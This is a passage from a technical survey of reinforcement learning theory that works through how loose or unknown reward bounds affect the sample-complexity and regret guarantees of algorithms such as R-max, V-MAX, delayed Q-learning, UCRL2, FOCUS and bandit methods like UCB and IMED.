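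The lemma as printed fails on a simple example. Suppose a familiar state leads to an unfamiliar one with a probability p per step that is just large enough to count. Collecting m visits to the unfamiliar state takes about m/p steps, all of which count towards the total. Since 1/p is proportional to H · V_max/ε, the total exceeds the lemma's limit once V_max/ε is large enough. Counting visits and attempts as in the proof for R-max would give R_max⁴ instead of R_max². The published argument therefore doesn't prove the theorem, though the theorem may still be true, because a step with a chance of discovery isn't necessarily an error.

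A fourth algorithm, delayed Q-learning, doesn't build a model, and its guarantee contains the highest power of R_max. The table shows how each stated guarantee changes if R_max is ten times too high, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Growth of the guarantee | Effect of a tenfold overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | R_max³/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 1,000 times larger |
| MBIE | R_max³/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 1,000 times larger |
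| MoR-MAX | R_max²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | 100 times larger |
| Delayed Q-learning | R_max⁴/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 10,000 times larger |

R_max and ε have the same exponent in every row, because overstating R_max amounts to demanding a stricter ε.

These multipliers apply to upper limits on the number of steps with a large error, so setting R_max ten times too high doesn't imply that R-max will take 1,000 times as long. Szita and Szepesvári call such bounds "extremely conservative" and note that people use much lower values of m in practice. One of Rao and Whiteson's test problems has four states, four actions, rewards up to 100 and a discount factor of 0.99. For an accuracy of 1% of V_max and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for MoR-MAX gives a batch size m of about 4 × 10¹², while Rao and Whiteson tried values up to about 1,000.

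### Estimating one action's reward

The cost of a loose bound is easiest to calculate for a single action. Suppose the learner wants to know an action's average reward to within 0.25, with 95% confidence. The usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which Strehl and colleagues use for rewards. If rewards lie in a range of width B, the number of samples that guarantees an accuracy of x with probability 1 − δ is

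n = B² ln(2/δ) / (2x²).

With B = 1 this is about 30 samples. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 but the learner knows only that they lie between 0 and 1,000, it is about 30 million. The formula doesn't depend on what the learner observes, so the learner has to collect all 30 million samples even if every reward so far has been exactly 0.5.

An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the observed rewards. Neufeld, György and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation*, describe one that the bandit algorithm UCB-V uses. For rewards with a range of B, and with the usual constant, the margin of error is

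√(2Vℰ/n) + 3Bℰ/n,

where V is the observed variance and ℰ is a logarithmic term, about 4 for 95% confidence. If all the rewards are the same, V is zero and only the second term remains. Setting 3 × 1,000 × 4/n equal to 0.25 gives n = 48,000, about 600 times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires. Versions of the bound with other constants give somewhat different numbers, around 40,000 in some cases, but the range enters linearly instead of as a square.

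When the range is right, the Bernstein bound requires more samples, 48 instead of 30 with B = 1 and no observed variance. But a range 1,000 times too wide multiplies the number of samples by 1,000 instead of by a million.

The number of samples needed grows linearly with the upper bound on rewards, whichever inequality is used, because the learner has to rule out rare large rewards. If rewards can reach 1,000, it must see almost 12,000 zeros in a row before it can be 95% confident that the average reward is below 0.25. The sample size given by Bernstein's inequality is within a factor of about four of this minimum.

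Neufeld and colleagues ran into the linear term when choosing among several random methods for estimating the same quantity. They use the negative square of each estimate as the bandit reward, so estimates with a range of r give rewards with a range of r². UCB-V then keeps using a method with a wide range for about r² steps, or 10,000 steps for r = 100, in case the observed variance is far too low. They recommend scaling each method by its own range rather than the widest range of any method, so that one wide range doesn't make the other methods look more uncertain than they are.

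### V-MAX and tempered optimism

R-max ignores what it has seen of a pair until the m-th visit. If one action has given a reward of 0 on every try and another has always given R_max, R-max treats them as equally good until then. V-MAX, Rao and Whiteson's algorithm, assumes only that the visits still to come will go as well as possible. After n visits out of m, it values a pair at

Q̃(s, a) = (n/m) · [R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s, a, s′) max Q̃(s′, a′)] + (1 − n/m) · V_max.

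R̂ is the average reward so far, T̂ gives the observed transition frequencies, the sum is over the next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. With no visits the estimate is V_max, and after m visits it is the ordinary estimate from the data.

Rao and Whiteson prove the same bound for V-MAX as for R-max, including the dependence on R_max³. The tempering therefore doesn't improve the guarantee, and a loose bound removes much of its practical benefit. Consider a bandit whose two arms always give rewards of 0 and 0.5. After n pulls of an arm, V-MAX estimates its value as (n/m) times its average reward plus (1 − n/m) times R_max. With R_max = 1, V-MAX pulls the better arm twice as often as the worse one, and stops pulling the worse arm after about 0.5m pulls of it. With R_max = 10, it pulls the two arms almost equally often and stops pulling the worse one only after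 0.95m pulls. If m also grows with the square of R_max, as the proof requires, the number of pulls wasted on the worse arm rises 190-fold. For R-max, which pulls both arms m times whatever R_max is, the number rises 100-fold.

The experiments compared V-MAX with R-max, MoR-MAX and MBIE on two small problems, averaging over 1,000 runs of 25,000 steps for each setting. In SixArms, a standard test, six actions lead with different probabilities to six states, and the most rewarding state is hard to reach. V-MAX collected far more reward than R-max and MoR-MAX, and about as much as MBIE. MoR-MAX, which has the strongest stated guarantee, did worst. Rao and Whiteson explain that MoR-MAX keeps replacing old batches of data, so every batch has to be large enough to include the rare transitions, while R-max needs to catch them in only one batch.

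Their second problem, Anchor, encourages the learner to stay where it is. In three of its four states, three actions give a moderate reward, while the fourth gives no reward but has a small chance of leading to the state with the maximum reward of 100. R-max and MoR-MAX spent a long time collecting rewards of 40 and 60. Only V-MAX consistently reached the maximum reward per step. MBIE came close but took much longer. V-MAX also did about equally well for any sufficiently large m, so it needed little tuning.

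Rao and Whiteson varied m and the size of MBIE's bonus, but not R_max, which is exactly right in Anchor. The best action there gives a reward of 100 on every step, so its estimate stays at V_max no matter how often the learner takes it, and V-MAX can settle on it immediately. If R_max were 1,000, the estimate would fall with each visit, and the learner would switch to less familiar actions whose estimates were higher. The insensitivity to m therefore probably depends on a tight bound. A loose bound should also affect MBIE. Rao and Whiteson set its bonus coefficient β to C · V_max and found that the results depend strongly on C, and a V_max ten times too high changes the bonus as much as a C ten times too high.

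### Separate upper bounds for each action

A single R_max must be at least as large as the highest reward anywhere in the environment, even if most states are far from that reward. Strehl and colleagues let the learner start from a separate upper limit U(s, a) for each state-action pair. They call U an admissible heuristic if it is never below the pair's true optimal value. For example, if a state is at least 100 steps away from any reward and γ = 0.99, no action in that state can be worth more than 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of V_max.

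With such a heuristic, the bound for R-max counts only the pairs for which U(s, a) is at least V*(s) − ε, rather than all SA pairs. Here V*(s) is the value of the best policy from state s. With high probability the learner never tries the remaining pairs, because another action in the same state always looks better. Suppose a state is worth 50 and has ten actions. If U is 100 for all ten, the learner may have to try each one m times. If prior knowledge lowers U to 40 for eight of them, it has to try only the other two.

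R-max still needs m visits to each remaining state-action pair, whether U exceeds V*(s) by 1 or by 1,000, and the largest value of U still determines m. A heuristic that is too low is worse than a loose one, because the learner may never try the best action. The method also requires many pieces of prior knowledge instead of the single value R_max.

### High initial values in Q-learning

A good heuristic helps delayed Q-learning more than it helps R-max. Delayed Q-learning starts each estimate at the heuristic value U(s, a) and always takes the action with the highest estimate. After m visits to a state-action pair, it averages the results and lowers the estimate only if the drop would be at least ε₁. Once an estimate falls below V*(s), the learner stops choosing that action. Each pair's estimate can therefore fall at most (U(s, a) − V*(s))/ε₁ times, and the sample bound grows with the sum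 of U(s, a) − V*(s) over all pairs. Strehl and colleagues point out that if U exceeds V* by only ε everywhere, the sample bound for delayed Q-learning improves greatly, while R-max's stays essentially the same.

By the same reasoning, high initial values delay learning. Suppose the value of an action in some state is 50 and γ = 0.99. With R_max = 1, its estimate starts at 100, which is 50 too high. With R_max = 10, it starts at 1,000, which is 950 too high, or 19 times the excess. The learner also needs 100 times as many visits before each update, and the chance of reaching a pair whose estimate is too high adds another factor of 10. If all pairs are like this one, the guarantee becomes 19,000 times larger.

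After every visit, ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Even-Dar and Mansour analysed the version with optimistic initial values in 2001. The delay caused by a high starting value depends strongly on α. Consider a state with a single action, which gives no reward and leads back to the same state. Its true value is 0, but each update moves the estimate towards 0.99 times its current value, so with α = 0.1 the estimate falls by only 0.1% per visit. The estimate takes about 4,600 visits to fall from 100 to 1, and about 6,900 to fall from 1,000 to 1. The looser bound therefore adds about 2,300 visits, much less than one would expect from the multipliers in the table.

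Another common choice is α = 1/n on the n-th visit, which makes each update smaller than the last. After n visits the estimate is about n^(−0.01) times its starting value. Falling from 100 to 1 then takes around 10²⁰⁰ visits, so the learner would never find out that the action is worthless. Starting at 1,000 multiplies the number of visits by 10¹⁰⁰.

Starting with low value estimates can be worse than starting with high ones and waiting for them to fall. Oh and Iyengar tested both approaches on chains of states with a reward of 0.001 at the left end and 1 at the right end, where each move goes the wrong way 20% of the time. On a chain of 10 states, delayed Q-learning collected an average total reward of about 4,325 over 10,000 steps, while Q-learning that explored by occasionally acting at random collected 2,435. On a chain of 50 states, delayed Q-learning collected 532 and Q-learning collected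 3. Occasional random moves almost never get a learner through 49 transitions when its other moves aim for the small reward nearby, while optimistic estimates keep leading it to states it doesn't know.

### What the problem itself requires

All the bounds so far are upper limits on errors for particular algorithms. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, prove a lower limit that applies to every algorithm. For rewards between 0 and 1, there is always an MDP on which the learner makes at least

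c₁ · SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(c₂/δ)

errors larger than ε with probability at least δ, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Their hard MDP has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives none, and the learner stays for a long time in whichever it enters. From a decision state, every action leads to the good or the bad state with equal probability, except one, whose chance of reaching the good state is higher by 16ε(1 − γ). Finding that action takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) tries per action, as in a bandit with nearly equal arms. The last factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from a waiting state before the decision state, where the learner spends about 1/(1 − γ) steps. No action it takes there is a mistake, but if it will choose badly in the decision state, its policy is already worse than ε-optimal on each of those steps.

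Lattimore and Hutter also give an algorithm that matches this limit up to logarithmic factors if each action has at most two possible next states. Without that condition, their bound is larger by a factor of S. The algorithm improves on earlier work by using variance-based confidence intervals. For example, they consider a state that the learner stays in with probability p > γ. An error in the estimate of p changes the state's value by about 1/(1 − γ)² times as much, so Hoeffding's inequality requires on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) visits. Because p > γ, the variance p(1 − p) is below 1 − γ, and using it reduces the number of visits by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

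If the largest real reward is R instead of 1, the lower bound is multiplied by R². Szita and Szepesvári quote an earlier lower bound, from Lihong Li's 2009 thesis, that contains R_max² explicitly. Neither result means that overstating R_max makes a problem harder, because the good state in the hard MDP actually gives the maximum reward, so the bound on rewards is tight. Telling the learner that rewards may reach 10 when they never exceed 1 changes neither the MDP nor the number of samples needed to tell its actions apart. R-max's sample guarantee still becomes 1,000 times larger, because the algorithm uses the stated bound to decide how many visits it needs and how far to travel to make them.

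Some of those extra samples are unavoidable, because a learner whose guarantee covers every reward up to the stated bound has to rule out rare large ones. Lattimore and Hutter's lower limit doesn't include these samples, because they assume the learner knows the reward function and has to learn only the transitions.

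## 2009–2025: Which quantities must be bounded for regret guarantees

The guarantees for R-max and delayed Q-learning rely on discounting, which turns a limit of R_max on each reward into a limit of V_max on the discounted total. Without discounting, a learner that can earn 1 per step can earn T in T steps, so a limit on single rewards puts no fixed limit on the total. Regret proofs for undiscounted learning therefore also limit another quantity, such as the time it takes to recover from a mistake, the total reward in an episode, or the cost of reaching a goal. Some of these proofs only require that such a limit exists, while others require the learner to know it.

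### Recovering from mistakes

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learner with the best long-run average reward per step, ρ*. Its regret after T steps is Tρ* minus the reward it has earned. Discounted regret is more lenient, because it compares the learner with the best policy from the learner's current state. If a learner breaks an irreplaceable machine and then acts optimally, its discounted regret stops growing, but its regret against ρ* keeps growing indefinitely.

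Jaksch and colleagues therefore assume that the MDP has a finite diameter D, meaning that for any two states some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. Their algorithm, UCRL2, works in phases.

1. From its data so far, the learner computes a confidence interval for the average reward of each state-action pair and a similar region for its transition probabilities. Every MDP that fits these intervals counts as plausible.
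2. It looks for the plausible MDP that allows the highest average reward, and for the policy that earns it.
3. It follows this policy until it has used some state-action pair as often in this phase as in all earlier phases together. Then it starts a new phase.

With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner has to know S, A and the range of the rewards, but not D. The true MDP is very probably among the plausible ones, and in it the learner can get from any state to any better one in about D steps, giving up at most 1 per step. Even an optimistic model therefore can't make one state look much more than D better than another.

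Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is an MDP with expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT). With S = 10, A = 10, D = 20 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound falls below T, the most a learner can lose, only after about 12 billion steps. The lower bound at that point is about 73,000. Most of this gap comes from the constants and the logarithm, since the two formulas otherwise differ only by a factor of √(DS), or about 14.

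If rewards run from r_min to r_max, the regret bound is proportional to r_max − r_min, so assuming a range ten times too wide makes the bound ten times larger.

### The span of the bias function

The diameter can greatly overstate how much reward a mistake loses. Suppose a learner earns 1 per step in a workshop. It sometimes ends up in a ditch, where it earns nothing and needs 100 steps on average to get out. From the workshop, it also has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of finding a storeroom, from which it can return in one step. The storeroom makes the diameter about 100,000, but being in the wrong place never loses the learner more than about 100 in reward.

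The bias function measures this loss. A state's bias is the total amount by which a policy's rewards, starting from that state, are expected to exceed or fall short of its long-run average. The span is the highest bias minus the lowest, for an optimal policy. In the example, the workshop's bias is 100 higher than the ditch's and 1 higher than the storeroom's, so the span is 100. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than D. If the learner can't return to some states, D is infinite, but the span can still be finite.

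A learner that knows an upper bound c on the span can use it to limit its optimism. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization*, compare the bonuses that different algorithms add to the estimated reward of a pair with N visits. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the bonus is

- R_max/((1 − γ)√N) with discounting,
- R_max · H/√N with episodes of H steps,
- max(c, R_max)/√N in their own algorithm, SCAL+.

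With R_max = 1, c = 100 and γ = 0.9999, the discounted bonus is 100 times the bonus in SCAL+. R_max is needed even when the span is known. A bandit has only one state, so its span is 0, but the learner still has to find out which arm has the highest mean reward. The regret of SCAL+ therefore grows with max(c, R_max).

Not knowing the span worsens regret guarantees less than it once did. Bartlett and Tewari's 2009 algorithm, REGAL, needs an upper bound on the span. Jaksch and colleagues report that a learner without such a bound can try increasingly large guesses, but its regret bound then grows with the number of states as S^(3/2) instead of S. In 2019 Zhang and Ji achieved the best possible regret growth, √(span · SAT), but their algorithm requires the span and has no known efficient implementation.

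Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, obtained the same growth without either drawback. Their algorithm, PMEVI-DT, also plans with a set of plausible MDPs, but it estimates from the data how much the bias can differ between states and reduces its optimistic values to stay within those estimates. It also assumes that the span is at most T^(1/5), where T is the planned number of steps. For a span of 100, this holds only if T is at least 10 billion. Like URMAX, the algorithm replaces an unknown limit with a guess that eventually becomes large enough.

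The regret bound for PMEVI-DT has a √T term and a second term that grows only slightly slower, as T^(9/20). Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, calculate that the √T term dominates only once T exceeds span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰ · A²⁰. For a span of 100, 10 states and 2 actions, that is about 10⁶⁶ steps.

### What it costs not to know the span

Zamir and colleagues treat the undiscounted problem as a discounted one with γ = 1 − 1/T, building on reductions by earlier researchers, including Zurek and Chen. V_max then equals T, so a regret bound proportional to V_max would be worthless. Their algorithm, FOCUS, avoids this by clipping its value estimates so that no state's estimate exceeds the lowest one by more than a fixed cap. The cap determines how far the learner will go to reach an unknown action, as V_max did in R-max.

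If the learner knows the span, it sets the cap to twice the span, and its regret is on the order of √(span · SAT) + span · S²A, up to logarithmic factors. If it doesn't know the span, it sets the cap to √(T/(S³A)), which grows with the length of the run, and the second term in the regret bound rises to span² · S³A. With ten states and two actions, a run of 80 million steps gives a cap of 200, just enough for a span of 100.

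In this example the extra term is 20,000 with a known span and 20 million without. Part of the increase is unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove that, without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee an extra term that grows with SA and a power of the span below 2. They construct two MDPs with the same numbers of states and actions but very different spans, and show that no single algorithm can meet such a bound on both. A learner that knows the span can behave differently on each from the start. For a span of 100, the square alone puts the unavoidable term on the order of 200,000 instead of 2,000.

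The extra term doesn't depend on T, so in a long enough run the learner loses little by not knowing the span. Deterministic MDPs are an exception, because their regret hardly grows with T when the span is known, and a cap that rises with T removes this advantage. Zamir and colleagues suggest first spending a limited number of steps on a procedure that estimates the diameter, such as one that Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann published in 2024. If it finishes in time, its estimate lies between D and 2D and can serve as the cap. Qian and colleagues mention another exception, where the learner can't reach some states and needs to know a bound on the span to get regret that grows only with the logarithm of T.

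In these papers, "without prior knowledge" means only that the learner doesn't know the span in advance. Boone and Zhang consider only MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1, and FOCUS uses the true reward of each action in its calculations. Neither result covers a learner that doesn't know the scale of its rewards.

### Episodes and burn-in

Episodes of a fixed length H make recovery easy, because the learner returns to the start after H steps whatever it has done. With rewards of at most 1 per step, it can lose at most H per episode and HK in K episodes. For problems in which the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next, every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

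min(√(SAH³K), HK)

on some MDP. In 2017 Azar and colleagues matched the square root, but only for large K, because their bound has an additional term of H³S²A.

The burn-in cost of an algorithm is the number of episodes after which its regret bound has the best possible order. With S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions and H = 100, the burn-in cost of the 2017 algorithm is S³AH³, or 10¹⁶ episodes. Later work reduced it to 10¹². The lower bound implies near-maximal regret only for the first SAH episodes, or one million.

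*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *Journal of the ACM*, 2025) removed the burn-in cost up to logarithmic factors by modifying an optimistic algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation. For each combination of state, action and step, the learner updates its model only when the number of visits reaches a power of 2, using only the visits since the last update. It then recalculates all its optimistic values and follows them until the next update.

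Rare updates solve a problem in the proof. The learner estimates transitions and future values from the same data, so errors in the two can reinforce each other. Earlier proofs replaced the estimated values with the true ones and showed that the difference eventually becomes small. It is not small early in learning, which is where the burn-in cost came from. Zhang and colleagues instead prove their bound for each possible schedule of updates, then take a union bound over all the schedules. If the learner updated after every episode, the number of schedules would be exponential in K. With doubling, each combination of state, action and step has at most about log₂K updates, and there are at most (4SAHK)^(SAH·log₂K + 1) schedules. Only the logarithm of this number enters the regret bound.

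The logarithmic factors are still large because the theorem multiplies SAH³K by the fifth power of log(SAHK/δ) under the root. In the example above, with δ = 0.05 and a leading constant of 1, the bound falls below HK only after about 3 × 10¹⁴ episodes. The theorem establishes how regret grows with S, A, H and K, but it doesn't guarantee useful learning after a million episodes.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that a loose reward bound can weaken regret guarantees less than it weakens the sample guarantees of R-max. If the best policy earns v* per episode, the expected regret grows as √(SAH²Kv*), even though the learner doesn't know v*. If the learner is told that an episode's total reward is at most B, rescaling the rewards to fit the theorem gives a regret of order √(SAHK · B · v*). Setting B ten times too high therefore increases the regret bound by a factor of √10, about 3.2.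 It also delays the point at which the regret bound becomes informative, since the number of episodes required is proportional to B/v*.

### Bounding the total instead of each step

Zhang and colleagues assume only that the rewards in an episode add up to at most H, so a single step may give all of it. In a game of 200 moves with a reward of 1 only for winning, the largest single reward and the largest total are both 1. A learner that knows only that each move gives at most 1 has to allow for a total of 200. An accuracy of 0.05 is 5% of the true maximum but only 0.025% of 200. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the relative accuracy, so the guaranteed bound on that number becomes 200², or 40,000, times larger.

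This accounts for two of the three powers of H in the episodic bound. The third arises because transitions may differ between steps, so the learner must learn H sets of transition probabilities instead of one. The table shows the number of episodes needed for an accuracy of x, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms.

| What the learner knows | Transitions | Episodes | Factor for H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
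| Total at most 1 | Same at every step | SA/x² | 1 |
| Each step at most 1 | Same at every step | SAH²/x² | 40,000 |
| Each step at most 1 | May differ by step | SAH³/x² | 8,000,000 |

The factor in the top row can be 1, which isn't obvious, because a longer episode gives the learner more opportunities to go wrong. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed grows polynomially with H even if the total reward is at most 1. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) reviews the work that disproved this. In 2020 Wang and colleagues gave an algorithm for which the number of episodes needed grows only as log³H. A faster algorithm soon followed, which needs about SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes, times logarithmic factors.

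Longer episodes also contain more data. If transition probabilities are the same at every step, an episode of 1,000 steps gives the learner 1,000 samples from them. The limit on the total reward also restricts individual rewards. Li and colleagues prove that if the learner can visit a state-action pair more than once in an episode, the pair's reward is at most 2S/H. Otherwise the learner could repeat a loop and collect more than 1 in total. With ten states and H = 1,000, any repeatable reward is at most 0.02, and only rewards that the learner can collect only once per episode may be larger.

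Li and colleagues removed H from the episode count. Their algorithm needs (SA)^O(S) · log(1/δ)/ε⁵ episodes, where O(S) stands for some constant multiple of S. Even if that constant is 1, the first factor is about 10¹³ for ten states and two actions, while log³H is only about 2,600 for episodes of a million steps. The result answers the theoretical question, but the algorithms with a logarithm are far better for any realistic H. The total number of steps also still grows with H, because each episode takes H steps.

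### Exploring before there is a reward

A limit on the total is all that a learner needs to know about the rewards while it explores. In reward-free exploration, the learner first collects data without seeing any rewards. Afterwards it receives a reward function and has to return an ε-optimal policy without further data. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that succeeds for every non-negative reward function with a total of at most 1. It needs on the order of

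(SA/ε²) · (S + log(1/δ))

episodes, times logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better.

For small numbers of failures this is about S²A/ε², compared with SA/ε² for a learner that sees rewards from the start. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the number of episodes rises from a million to a billion. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, explain that a learner that knows the rewards can concentrate on the transitions that lead to high reward, while one that doesn't must learn all transitions equally well. For a single reward function, the learner only needs to predict the average value of the next state. To prepare for any reward function, it must estimate the probability of every next state, which takes up to S times as many samples.

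The limit on rewards lets the learner determine which states it can ignore. Zhang, Du and Ji give the example of a state that the learner enters with a small probability on each step and then never leaves. If this probability is one in a million and an episode has 1,000 steps, the learner reaches the state in about one episode in 1,000, and may not see it in the first few hundred. But since the total reward in an episode is at most 1, a policy that ignores the state loses at most about 0.001 per episode on average. Their algorithm collects data with a modified version of R-max and needs fewer samples of state-action pairs that are hard to reach.

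The learner can even receive the limit after exploration, because it can rescale the rewards then. But if the total reward can reach B, the learner must explore until ε is 0.1/B to get within 0.1 of the best total, so it needs to know B to decide when to stop exploring.

The extra factor of S arises only in problems where each state has to be learned separately. Wagenmaker and colleagues study linear MDPs, where transitions and rewards are linear functions of d known features of each state and action. They give a reward-free algorithm that needs on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes. They also prove that even a learner that sees the rewards needs on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes on some problems. Apart from the powers of H, then, not seeing the rewards does not increase the worst-case number of episodes needed in linear MDPs.

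### Reaching a goal

In many tasks an episode ends when the learner reaches a goal, not after a fixed number of steps, H. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the learner tries to reach the goal at the lowest expected total cost. If every step costs 1, this lowest cost is the shortest expected travel time, and the diameter is the largest such time over all choices of start and goal. As Qian and colleagues note, the time to the goal is random and the learner doesn't know it in advance. Setting H very high to allow enough time doesn't help, because the guarantees for episodes of H steps become useless as H grows.

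Bounding the cost of each step does not bound the total cost. Suppose one route always costs 10 and another usually costs 5, but once in a million trips the second leads to a swamp that takes a billion steps to leave, each costing 1. The second route costs about 1,005 on average, but a learner that has taken it 1,000 times has probably never seen the swamp. If the learner knows that it can reach the goal from any state at an expected cost of at most B, then a swamp it enters with probability p adds at most pB to the expected cost under the best policy. The learner can then calculate how many trips without a swamp are enough to trust the route. Without B, the argument against stopping rules for bandits with rare, large rewards also applies here.

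Even knowing B may not be enough if some steps have zero cost. Suppose a learner can reach the goal immediately at a cost of 1, or wait at zero cost and reach it with an unknown probability p on each step. The lowest expected cost is at most 1 for every p. Waiting is the best policy if p is one in a million, because it eventually reaches the goal at zero cost, but it never reaches the goal if p is 0. By the same argument as for rare rewards, no finite amount of data can guarantee a policy with an expected cost within, say, 0.5 of the lowest for every p.

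Either of two further limits solves the problem. If the learner knows that the best policy reaches the goal within 1,000 steps on average, about 3,000 unsuccessful waits rule out waiting as the best policy with 95% confidence. If each wait costs at least 0.01, waiting is cheaper than paying only if p is above 0.01, so about 300 unsuccessful waits are enough. As the minimum cost approaches zero, the number of waits needed grows without bound.

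The learner can still achieve low regret without any of this knowledge by waiting up to k times on its k-th attempt and then paying. If p is 0, it pays 1 on every attempt, which is the best it could do. If p is one in a million, it pays 1 less and less often, and its total expected regret never exceeds a million.

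## 2015–2023: Bandits show that the upper end of the range is the hard part

The regret bounds for UCRL2, PMEVI-DT and FOCUS all assume that rewards lie in a known range. Theorists who dropped this assumption in bandits found that a learner can match the best long-run guarantees if it knows only the largest possible reward, provided that very large losses are rare enough. Knowing only the smallest possible reward doesn't improve the achievable rates.

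### Two kinds of regret bound

A distribution-dependent bound describes how regret grows on one fixed bandit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mean rewards of two arms differ by Δ, the regret of UCB is on the order of ln T/Δ. Over a million steps, this expression is about 138 for Δ = 0.1 and 13,800 for Δ = 0.001. In the second case, however, regret can't exceed ΔT, which is 1,000.

A distribution-free bound must hold for every gap Δ. In this example the worst gap is about 0.0037, where ln T/Δ and ΔT are both about 3,700. In general, the two are equal when Δ = √(ln T/T), and both are then √(T ln T), which is the order of UCB's distribution-free bound.

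A learner that knows the range can have both kinds of guarantee. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, note that UCB combines rates of ln T and √(T ln T), and that KL-UCB-switch, an algorithm from 2019, achieves √(KT) for K arms and the best possible constant in front of ln T. KL-UCB-switch builds on KL-UCB. Garivier and Cappé (2011) proved in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* that KL-UCB has a better regret bound than UCB for all bounded rewards.

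Overstating the range weakens these guarantees. Over T rounds with rewards in a range of width B, UCB adds a bonus of B√(2 ln T/N) to the average reward of an arm pulled N times. It stops pulling a worse arm roughly when this bonus falls to Δ, the gap between that arm's mean reward and the best arm's. This takes 2B² ln T/Δ² pulls, so a range ten times too wide leads to 100 times as many pulls of the worse arm.

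Hadiji and Stoltz tested how UCB performs with different values of B, the reward range it is given. They used ten arms, one with a mean of 0.6 and nine with a mean of 0.5, in 300 runs of 100,000 steps each. The widest range of any arm was 1.2. With B = 1.2, an arm's exploration bonus falls to 0.1, the gap between the means, after about 3,300 pulls. With B ten times too large, this would take about 330,000 pulls, more than the whole run, and UCB did no better than choosing arms at random.

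Understating the range can be just as bad. When the rewards varied a lot, UCB's regret grew linearly whether B was 10 or 100 times too small. When they varied little, a B that was 10 times too small improved the results, because the range was much larger than the noise. With a B that was 100 times too small, regret again grew linearly.

### When only the losses are unlimited

Some problems have a natural best outcome but no natural worst one. Honda and Takemura (2015), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a New Bandit Algorithm for Semi-Bounded Rewards*, give the example of choosing among network sources for the same data, where the reward is the negative of the delay. A delay can't be less than zero, but it can be very long. An engineer could impose a time limit, but would usually set it far above ordinary delays, leaving the learner with a range that is much too wide.

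They calculate how this affects kl-UCB, a version of KL-UCB for bounded rewards. Suppose two arms have means of 0.8 and 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the learner assumes that rewards can fall to −99, its range is 100 times too wide, and by their formula its regret is about 115 times larger. The regret grows without limit as the assumed worst reward falls.

Their own algorithm, Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence (IMED), needs only the upper limit, which they set to 1. It estimates how easily an arm's rewards so far could have come from an arm better than the current best. It does this with D_inf(F, μ), the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed distribution F and any distribution with a mean above μ and no rewards above 1. The smaller D_inf is, the more pulls the learner needs to tell the two apart. By a classical lower bound, any algorithm whose regret grows more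 slowly than every power of T on every bandit in the class must pull a worse arm at least about ln T/D_inf times.

Suppose that one arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and another always gives 0. If no reward can exceed 1, an arm with a mean of 0.5 must give a positive reward at least half the time. The closest alternative to the second arm therefore gives 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Each zero is half as likely under this alternative, so D_inf is ln 2, or about 0.69. Over a million steps, the learner needs about 20 pulls of the second arm to rule the alternative out.

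If rewards can reach 1,000 instead, the alternative can give a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.0005. D_inf falls to about 0.0005, so the learner needs about 27,600 pulls.

Lowering the bottom of the range has no such effect. Letting the dead arm also lose a million wouldn't create a closer alternative, because any chance of such a loss would lower the alternative's mean. Honda and Takemura prove this in general. If an alternative puts some probability below the lowest reward in the known range, moving that probability up to the lowest reward raises the alternative's mean without making it easier to tell apart from the observed distribution. D_inf is therefore the same whether or not the learner knows the lower limit.

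The asymmetry arises because the learner keeps pulling arms that look good and leaves arms that look bad. If early samples miss an arm's rare, very large loss, the learner keeps pulling the arm and discovers the loss, but if they miss a rare, very large gain, the learner may leave the arm and never discover the gain.

### How IMED works

IMED pulls each arm once. After that it always pulls the arm with the smallest index, which for an arm with N pulls is

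N · D_inf(F̂, μ̂\*) + ln N,

where F̂ is the distribution of the arm's rewards so far and μ̂\* is the highest average of any arm. For the arm with the highest average, D_inf is zero and only ln N remains.

In the example, suppose the learner has pulled the good arm 1,000 times and its average is exactly 0.5. The good arm's index is then 6.9. After seven zeros, the dead arm's index is 7 × 0.69 + ln 7 = 6.8, so the learner tries it again. After the eighth zero, the dead arm's index is 7.6, and the learner doesn't try it again until it has pulled the good arm 2,048 times. Each further try of the dead arm requires about twice as many pulls of the good arm, so the dead arm's total number of pulls grows only as the logarithm of T.

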